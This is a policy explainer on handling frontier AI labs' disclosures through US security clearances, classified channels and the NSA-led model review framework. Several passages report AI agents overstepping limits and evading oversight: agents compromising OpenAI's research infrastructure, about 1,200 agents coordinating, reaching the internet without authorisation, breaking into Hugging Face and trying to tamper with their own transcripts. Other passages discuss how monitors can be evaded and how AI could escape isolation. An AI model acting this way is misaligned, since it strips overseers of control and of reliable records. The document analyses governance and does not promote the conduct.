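# Security clearances and classified handling of frontier AI lab disclosures

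## What AI labs would disclose and why it is sensitive

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things about their own research that outsiders can't see, including which models they run internally before release, how much of the research those models now do, and what has gone wrong. Governments have begun to ask for this information. Some proposals would handle these disclosures under the system the United States built for military and nuclear secrets, with security clearances for readers, guarded reading rooms, and criminal penalties for leaks. How well that system would suit a disclosure depends heavily on what the disclosure contains.

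Suppose a lab tells the US government that an unreleased model now runs most of the lab's training experiments. The lab attaches a breakdown of how it uses its computing power, a description of a new training method, and a log of the model's unauthorized actions.

The case is invented, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on the company's website in September, discloses some of the same kinds of information. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) for every workday of human labour. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model had critical hacking abilities. Over the following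 week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop.

So a lab can choose to publish compute trends and incidents. But OpenAI did not include any training method, and it reserved the right to protect "security and proprietary information" in later reports. Its record of incidents was also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported the same week that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

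Outsiders can do little to fill such gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that they can learn about a public product from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but have none of these sources for a model used inside a company. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some information about internal use, mostly in summary.

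### The proposed indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of what a lab could report. It covers fourteen indicators and assesses how sensitive the answer to each would be.

| Indicator | What it would measure | Sensitivity, per Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | Computing power by use: training, experiments, internal agents, customers | High |
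| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | High |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of human review | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high |
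| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Moderate to high |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a share of all research spending | Moderate |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Low to moderate |
| Human–AI comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Low to moderate |
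| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the lab's checks catch | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Low to moderate |
| Research benchmarks | Scores on AI research tasks | Low |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up | Low |

The ratings mostly reflect commercial and reputational damage. Compute distribution scores high because it would show rivals both how much computing power a lab has and how productively it uses it. Staff surveys score low because they are subjective and tell a competitor little, which also limits their use to a government. Capital share looks like a decent compromise. It is simply

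compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100,

and it exposes no techniques. But it can rise because chips got dearer or a training run got bigger, with no more automation than before.

A lab could report all fourteen items without revealing its training methods. For governments, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates. They name four promising candidates: compute distribution, capital share, subversion incidents, and AI's role in high-stakes decisions.

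Labs would disclose how they split research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers, which is close to the breakdown a competitor would most like to have. These figures are needed to better estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months, which depends largely on *r*. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate with *r* above 1, hold its pace at exactly 1, and slow down below 1. Existing central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are based on thin data. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some of the people asking for reports work at labs that would have to provide them.

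### From headline figures to methods

Headline figures are the least sensitive part of the invented disclosure, and labs already publish them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a broader snapshot, covering how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its compute goes. By its measure, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

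The public and private versions of a lab's report can differ even on a headline figure. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government that received only the public sentence would not have learned how close the estimate was to two or that a higher figure was plausible, which it presumably wanted to know.

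The sensitivity of oversight descriptions is harder to judge. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) sorts disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Within safety mitigations, it distinguishes accounts of how a lab trains a model to behave well, which reveal few weaknesses, from accounts of the monitors that catch a model behaving badly, which may show an attacker, or the model, how to get past them. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A write-up of such an exercise helps the people who repair the monitors, but it would also help anyone who wanted to evade them.

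Charnock and colleagues nevertheless put the following four questions at the top of their list, as the ones with large benefits and small risks:

- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

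The question about monitoring is in slight tension with their own warning. Saying that a lab watches for attempts to disable logging is fairly harmless. The rule that triggers the alarm is more sensitive, and a regulator who wants to know whether the monitoring works will eventually ask for it.

Incident logs raise the same difficulty more sharply. Chan and colleagues propose recording what the AI system attempted in each incident, when and in what setting, how the lab detected it, how severe it was and why it happened. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows what an entry might contain. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Publishing those facts poses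 little danger, but the working exploit and the exact means of detection should be kept in a separate, restricted file.

Similarly, labs can usually publish the findings of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, announced a leap in the hacking abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it. But the prompts that drew out the behaviour and the model's answers are dangerous to share.

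Methods are the most sensitive part, and they tend to reappear in reports meant to leave them out, because checking a claimed speed-up requires looking at what got faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk of agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lost almost nothing important to redaction. These are only two assessments, but the difference fits the obvious explanation that evidence of how fast a lab's research is moving largely reveals how the lab does that research.

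### Three kinds of harm from a leak

"Sensitive" covers at least three different worries, and a measure that deals with one can be useless against another.

If a competitor obtains the training method, the lab loses part of its lead. Disclosing compute figures can also do damage, even though nobody can copy them. Charnock and colleagues note that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own research. The remedies are mostly commercial. The lab can report normalised figures instead of raw ones, give details to regulators first and to the public later, or bind outside reviewers with non-disclosure agreements. It would also want to know whether an official who reads the file might work for a rival next year. A security clearance does little to address that risk, because changing employers isn't a sign of disloyalty.

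A foreign state can send spies, bribe or threaten staff, and break into government networks as well as the lab's. It may also have the computing power to use a stolen method. A non-disclosure agreement will not hinder it, but vetted readers, isolated computers and secure rooms might. Governments designed classified handling for this threat.

Foreign states may also care about figures that competitors could ignore. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that a state might threaten or take pre-emptive action if it expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead this way. That risk could justify keeping even the headline figures secret, but the same researchers suggest that countries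 share incidents and develop norms for reporting early-warning signs, because a government that has to guess may guess wrong. The argument for secrecy from other states is much stronger for the training method than for the headline figures.

Some people would also use the content directly to hurt someone. A criminal group could do far more with a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, an unpatched software flaw or a usable biological protocol than with a training method that needs an enormous computing cluster. The best protection is often to leave the operative detail out of the disclosure, or to fix the flaw before describing it. Patching a flaw removes most of its danger, but a biological protocol stays dangerous and needs tight control for as long as it exists. Wider sharing can sometimes help, because if one lab finds a trick that defeats its safeguards, the other labs need to hear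 about it, even if they are competitors.

In the invented disclosure, the compute breakdown mainly needs protection from competitors, and the training method needs protection from both competitors and foreign states. Most of the incident log can circulate widely once someone removes the exploits and detection rules. Giving the whole disclosure the strictest protection would be simple, but it would keep the incidents from many of the people who could learn from them.

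### Trade secrets, classified information and need to know

The law treats commercial secrets and state secrets separately. Under US federal law, business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The lab decides what to protect and may publish it whenever it chooses. Information becomes a state secret, which in US practice means classified information, when a government official formally decides that a leak would damage national security. The government then decides who may read it and when it becomes public. A description of a training method could be both a trade secret and a state secret, and the lab could then no longer choose to release it.

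Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three classification levels by the harm officials could reasonably expect from a leak. Leaked Confidential information would cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Companies also stamp papers "confidential", and researchers write of "confidential reporting" to governments, but neither use makes information classified. The levels measure only harm to the nation, so information would not qualify even as Confidential merely because a leak could ruin one American lab and benefit another.

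A personnel clearance is the government's finding that it may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. To read a particular classified file, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their government work requires that information. An analyst who studies foreign submarines, for example, has no need to know what is in a lab's incident log, even with a Top Secret clearance.

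If applied carefully, the need-to-know rule could separate the parts of a disclosure quite well. Officials who track the pace of AI research would see the compute breakdown, technical evaluators would see the incident log, and very few people would see the training method. The rule works less well for warnings that have to reach other companies. An engineer at a rival lab who could fix the same security flaw this week may have no clearance, and protecting that lab's own systems does not by itself count as work for the government.

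## Proposals to handle lab disclosures in classified channels

Calls for "classified channels" between AI labs and the US government can mean four different things, depending on what would move and in which direction:

- The government sends threat intelligence to lab employees who hold clearances.
- Labs send information about their own work to officials who hold clearances.
- Inspectors with clearances work inside the labs.
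- Frontier research itself moves into secure facilities.

Only the flow from labs to cleared officials would carry the kind of disclosure governments have begun to ask for, and it is probably the least developed of the four. Several well-known oversight plans provide for reporting or access but not for clearances.

### Threat intelligence for lab staff

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on what would become its AI Action Plan. In its March submission, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could share threat information, and for faster clearances for people in the industry. If nobody at a lab has a clearance, an intelligence agency may be unable to warn the lab that a foreign service is targeting its training cluster without exposing how the agency found out. OpenAI, in its submission the same month, emphasized a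 voluntary partnership between labs and the federal government that would offer labs benefits such as relief from state AI laws. The Action Plan, released in July 2025, included a new centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about threats to AI security.

Sharing intelligence with labs is the least controversial of these ideas, since a lab gives up little and some staff at banks and power companies already hold clearances for the same purpose. The government learns nothing about what a lab is doing this way. But once a lab has a few cleared employees and a secure line for receiving warnings, it might also use them to send disclosures.

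OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law would give classified information to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, but not to the labs. National security agencies would lend staff and data on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats to CAISI and give it access to classified computers. Labs would share measurements of how far AI is improving itself, but the blueprint does not call for CAISI to classify them. It would also have developers publish CAISI's findings, which could be difficult if a test relied on classified intelligence.

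Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements the blueprint relies on do not exist in usable form, and that putting them in place may be harder than gathering the intelligence. A draft House bill implies a CAISI budget of roughly $100 million a year. Khan expects the cost of scarce experts and classified computing to strain that budget more than the cost of running tests.

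### Lab information for cleared officials

The closest thing to a bill for classified disclosure is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the Secretary of Energy asked, their developers would have to provide the code, the training data, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and detailed information about the training. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

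The Energy Department would then offer "standardized and classified testing" and, where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Those testers would presumably need clearances, but the bill never mentions clearances. It also doesn't specify who may read the submitted files, where the department must keep them, or whether another agency may ask for a copy. Trade secrets in the files would be protected only by general federal law. This is a strange gap in a bill that would classify the testing itself, given how valuable the model weights alone are.

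The Energy Department is a sensible choice of host. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, already runs classified supercomputers. An earlier Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, cited those machines as a reason to give the department a leading role. That bill, which lapsed, would have allocated $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides no new funding. The department would have 90 days to set up a programme that could receive several companies' most valuable files. The same review called the scheme de facto regulation, because companies would face penalties for withholding information even though the department would gain no formal power to regulate them. The bill went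 to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AGORA still listed it as unenacted in February 2026.

Researchers who want labs to report on automation have mostly proposed measures short of classification. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive indicators only with outside auditors or key government decision-makers. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory, standardised reporting, and the main text of their paper doesn't mention clearances or classification. The voluntary pre-release reviews under the June 2026 executive order involve a classified benchmark, but they focus more on finished models than on the research behind them.

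Classified reporting may still become more likely. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, a classified channel would be a natural way for him to hear from labs.

### Inspectors inside the labs

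Outside evaluators already work inside at least one lab. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to do so on its own and made the access permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Its opening outline of the plan does not mention clearances or classification. The proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

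The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026, is milder and creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, including an independent outside auditor or evaluator that would report to a committee of the company's board. Mascellino's account of the two-page accord doesn't mention clearances.

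Chan, Winter and colleagues leave open whether embedded inspectors should be government staff or accredited private auditors. They cite two precedents: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses the nuclear precedent for a more drastic purpose, checking that labs obey an international halt on certain research. Scher would add monitoring software on researchers' work devices, controlled work environments and review of papers before publication, all measures familiar to people who have worked with classified material.

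The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its employees to hold clearances, even though much of what an inspector sees at a power plant is unclassified. An inspector at an AI lab would not legally need a clearance to read the lab's unclassified research. The inspector would need one if they brought in secret material, such as a test of weapons knowledge built from intelligence reports, or if the government classified part of the lab's own work. This may be why proposals for embedded evaluators contain so little about clearances.

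### Research inside secure facilities

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for moving AI research itself into classified facilities. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build AI that surpasses people. A few hundred leading researchers would move from the labs to a secure location. They would work in SCIFs, rooms that the government accredits for handling certain intelligence, and the most important computers would have no connection to outside networks. Aschenbrenner meant this partly as a forecast and partly as advice, arguing that no start-up could by itself keep such a technology from Chinese spies. A more extreme version would make AI research secret from the moment of creation, as US law does for nuclear weapons design.

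Disclosure would hardly be a separate problem under Aschenbrenner's plan, since the government would already be involved in the work. But US policy in late 2026 looks quite different. Trump told reporters at the time of the accord that AI firms should police themselves. In Congress, government control remains mainly a contingency. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department draw up options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely.

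Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest a much smaller step. Governments could require labs to run certain tests and automated research systems on isolated computers, such as air-gapped machines with no link to outside networks. The isolation would have to prevent an AI system from escaping as well as prevent theft. A company could do this with its own staff, without security clearances.

### The argument for cleared channels

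Few of these proposals explain why a lab's disclosures, in particular, belong in the classified system. The argument that fits them best has four premises:

1. Regulators need detailed information about labs' research.
2. The details are worth stealing.
3. Ordinary agencies cannot protect them.
4. Cleared channels can.

Regulators need detail to check a lab's claims. If a lab reports no attempts at sabotage last quarter, its AI systems may have behaved well or may have evaded detection, and a regulator can't tell which without knowing something about the monitoring. Labs may also define a "defect" or a "human review" differently, which makes their summary figures hard to compare. Khan raises a related problem with OpenAI's blueprint, under which a lab would write its own safety framework, report on its compliance, and choose what to redact from the report. The annual audit would check compliance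 with the framework but not the redactions. Khan proposes that labs file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator.

Still, a regulator can see a detail without keeping a copy of it. An evaluator could read the training code at the lab and take away only a conclusion. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors never saw the proprietary parts. Somebody would have to verify that the review ran every time it should, that nobody had tricked the AI, and that the AI was not itself sabotaging the check. These are hard problems, but the need for detail is still a better reason to give regulators access than to send files to Washington. Tracking how fast research is becoming automated, for example, doesn't require a lab to hand over its weights.

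Training methods and weights are clearly worth stealing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls weights and training infrastructure valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's files on AI chips and supercomputing while secretly working with companies in China. Methods can also take little computing power to try out. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 AI chips provide. A thief might therefore test a stolen idea without a giant data centre, although some innovations help only at large scale.

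The same finding also weakens the case for classification, because a rival could discover such an idea independently and at little cost. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If methods spread at a similar pace, many will lose most of their value within a year or two. Under Executive Order 13526, however, an official who cannot name an earlier date for declassification normally sets one ten years away. Some of what labs would report is also barely secret now, such as headcount, which anyone can estimate from LinkedIn.

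Ordinary agencies have a poor record of protecting sensitive files. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2020 Russian hackers used an update to SolarWinds software to enter the networks of several departments, including Treasury and Commerce. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Commerce Secretary's email through Microsoft's cloud service. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a lab's lawyers would have good reason to raise the 2023 breach before the lab emailed CAISI a description of a training method.

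But "cannot" is too strong. All three attacks reached systems with some connection to the internet, and an agency can disconnect a computer without classifying what is on it. The theft of the background checks is also an uncomfortable example for supporters of cleared channels. Many of the stolen files were clearance application forms listing people's debts, foreign contacts and relatives, and the government had kept them on an unclassified network.

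Classified systems have had some security successes. The SolarWinds attackers got into the Energy Department's business networks, including those of its nuclear weapons agency, but the department said it had found no effect on its essential national security functions. Separate networks make remote hacking much harder but not impossible. In 2008, a worm on a USB stick got into the US military's classified networks.

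People with clearances have caused most of the famous losses of classified information. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, one of the closest historical parallels to Aschenbrenner's secure research site. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, took a large collection in 2013. A decade later, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, for posting classified reports in an online chat group.

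Two losses of hacking tools are more relevant to AI labs, because the labs' incident logs may also contain working exploits. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the NSA, and within about a month attackers had used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. The same year WikiLeaks began publishing hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had taken from the agency. The CIA's own review concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the tools had gone secretly to a foreign state instead. Other thefts may therefore have gone undetected.

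Supporters of cleared channels reply that these channels should be compared with the alternatives. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought, and a government that leaves a lab's secrets on an ordinary network still risks a leak. Supporters can add that Manning and Teixeira could browse huge stores of reports that had little to do with their jobs. A training method that only twelve people may read, on one isolated machine that logs every visit, is much less exposed. That reply seems right about casual leakers and most remote hackers. It is less convincing about Schulte, who worked in a specialised unit and stole the tools it had built.

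A cleared channel would also protect only the government's copy. The lab would keep the original on its own networks, and OpenAI's own agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. A foreign spy service would probably target whichever copy was easier to reach. Anyone who insists on cleared readers for fear of theft therefore also has reason to want similar security at the lab. Securing the lab that way would move it towards Aschenbrenner's secure site, which is a far bigger change than a reporting rule.

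Labs may worry about authorised readers as well as spies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, were reporting informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed oversight scheme could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. An official with a Top Secret clearance could misuse a lab's disclosure in this way without leaking it.

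## Classified reviews of frontier models in the United States

The US government has tested frontier models in classified settings since 2024. These reviews collect little of the information that Chan and colleagues want labs to report, but they are the closest thing to a working classified channel between the labs and the government. Any scheme for classified disclosure would probably build on them.

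### From nuclear weapons to hacking

In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, testing it by trying to get it to reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

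The secrecy mainly protected the government's knowledge, not Anthropic's. A tester has to know which answers are correct to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, and the government keeps many of the correct answers secret. Anthropic did not disclose the findings publicly, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

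The reviews later expanded to other dangers and other companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models for national security risks before release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering joint research and pre-deployment evaluations. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Some evaluations reportedly took place in classified settings.

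The government soon became less open about this work. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its page about the new agreements, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA, but pointed out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

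The underlying dispute was over who should do the testing. The Washington Post had reported in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The argument for the NSA is that it breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, so it should be good at recognising a dangerous hacking tool. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes told a conference it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable models.

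### A model's path through the review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, which asks labs for up to 30 days of early access. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

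The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for labs whose models score above a threshold. The order calls each such model a "covered frontier model". "Trusted partners", which may include operators of critical infrastructure, can then get these models early and use them to strengthen their own defences.

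The White House finished the framework around August 1 and previewed it to companies in meetings on August 4, but has not published the text. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and to other outlets.

| Step | In the published order | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A lab may ask whether a model under development is covered | Officials prefer models close to release |
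| Benchmark | Classified tests of hacking ability, with a threshold | Covered models are closed, "state of the art" and a national security risk; the last two terms lack clear definitions |
| Decision | The NSA director decides after consulting other officials | Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review |
| Access | The government gets the model for up to 30 days | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
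| Early release | The lab and the government choose trusted partners together | Which partners qualify remains unclear |
| Results | The government shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No details |

Under the order, the 30 days come before the lab releases the model to other trusted partners, so the government could have a model well over a month before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

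The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that ran most of a lab's research would not be covered if it were poor at breaking into computers. That combination is unlikely, since both jobs depend heavily on programming skill, but the government still couldn't tell from a high score how much of the lab's research the model does.

Participation is voluntary, but as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote, "You can't decline the label." This is clearest for models already on the market, which the NSA can presumably test like any other customer. The government knows least about unreleased models and is also least able to label them, because the agency would normally need the lab to hand the model over, and the order leaves that decision to the lab.

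The last step matters most to a lab that wants to fix problems in its model. The phrase "as appropriate" lets officials decide how much to pass on, so a lab might learn that its model crossed the threshold but not which attacks the model carried out successfully. If the details were classified, the lab's cleared employees couldn't simply forward them to the engineers who train the model.

The limits on employees' access are harder to interpret because Axios did not specify whose employees would be restricted. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took them to be the lab's own staff. Labs use their newest models for research well before releasing them, so locking researchers out for a month would slow that work and give labs a reason to submit models as late as possible.

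But the order also requires protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and "insider-risk" when the government receives a model. A lab's lawyers would ask the government for secure storage, access logs and limits on staff, so these measures may be meant to protect the lab's property. This reading fits the order slightly better, although only the unpublished text could settle it. If it's right, the government already has rules for guarding a lab's most valuable file without necessarily classifying it.

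It is also unclear who runs the reviews day to day. Under the order, the NSA director decides what is covered, but *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department managed the process and had used it for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun submitting models through the new programme.

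Officials intervened in model releases before the framework existed. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, two weeks after an export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on July 9, and later that month Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

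### Models a lab never plans to release

The 30-day window is counted back from the day a lab plans to give its model to trusted partners, so there is no window if the lab plans no release. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole".

The institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside the leading labs were about two months ahead of the public ones. The lag can be longer. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it in December 2024. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has never released a model, and the institute says the government has no visibility into it. The order lets a lab ask about models "under development", but doesn't make clear whether, or at what stage, the government could then test them.

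This gap is a more serious problem than any flaw in the benchmark for tracking how much AI research is now done by AI, because labs use these internal models to speed up their research. The institute worries more about security. A foreign state that stole an undisclosed model could get better hacking tools than the US government has for defence, and an employee could misuse such a model before any official knew it existed. The institute wrote in July, and if reports about the August framework are accurate, the officials' preference for nearly finished models widens the gap.

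The institute offers three remedies:

- The agencies could interpret the voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
- The president could require leading labs to submit them.
- Labs could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the capabilities of their best internal models, the computing power they devote to running them, and known vulnerabilities.

All three would use the same trigger. A lab would have to disclose any system that matched or beat the company's best score on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. This would prevent a lab from avoiding review by calling a model unfinished, or by altering it slightly and saying it had no plans to release that version.

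A lab cannot know when a model has reached the trigger without running the benchmark, which is classified. The NSA would have to clear some of the lab's staff and install the tests in a secure room at the lab, or the lab would have to keep sending new versions to the government. The institute suggests adding other dangers later, such as biological weapons, but it does not propose a test of research ability. A lab could therefore make a large advance in automated research without reaching the trigger, as long as the model's hacking score stayed below the company's best.

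Compulsory submission would also need legal authority from outside the order. Section 3 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Having to submit a model is not quite the same as needing a licence to release it, but the order doesn't require submission either.

Monthly reports look like the most useful of the three for tracking research. They would show how much computing power goes to internal models, which is close to one of the indicators Chan and colleagues favour, and the lab would not have to hand over a model. Officials would still have to trust the lab's figures unless someone checked them.

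### The dispute over secret rules

Critics from both parties have attacked the secrecy, and most object to more than the classified benchmark. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", because it amounts to secret, voluntary rules for an extremely important technology. The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons.

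The order makes only the benchmarking process classified, so calling the framework "secret" does not mean it is classified. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the framework appears to be unclassified, partly because officials disclosed it to private companies. That disclosure isn't conclusive, since officials can show classified papers to company staff who hold clearances. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

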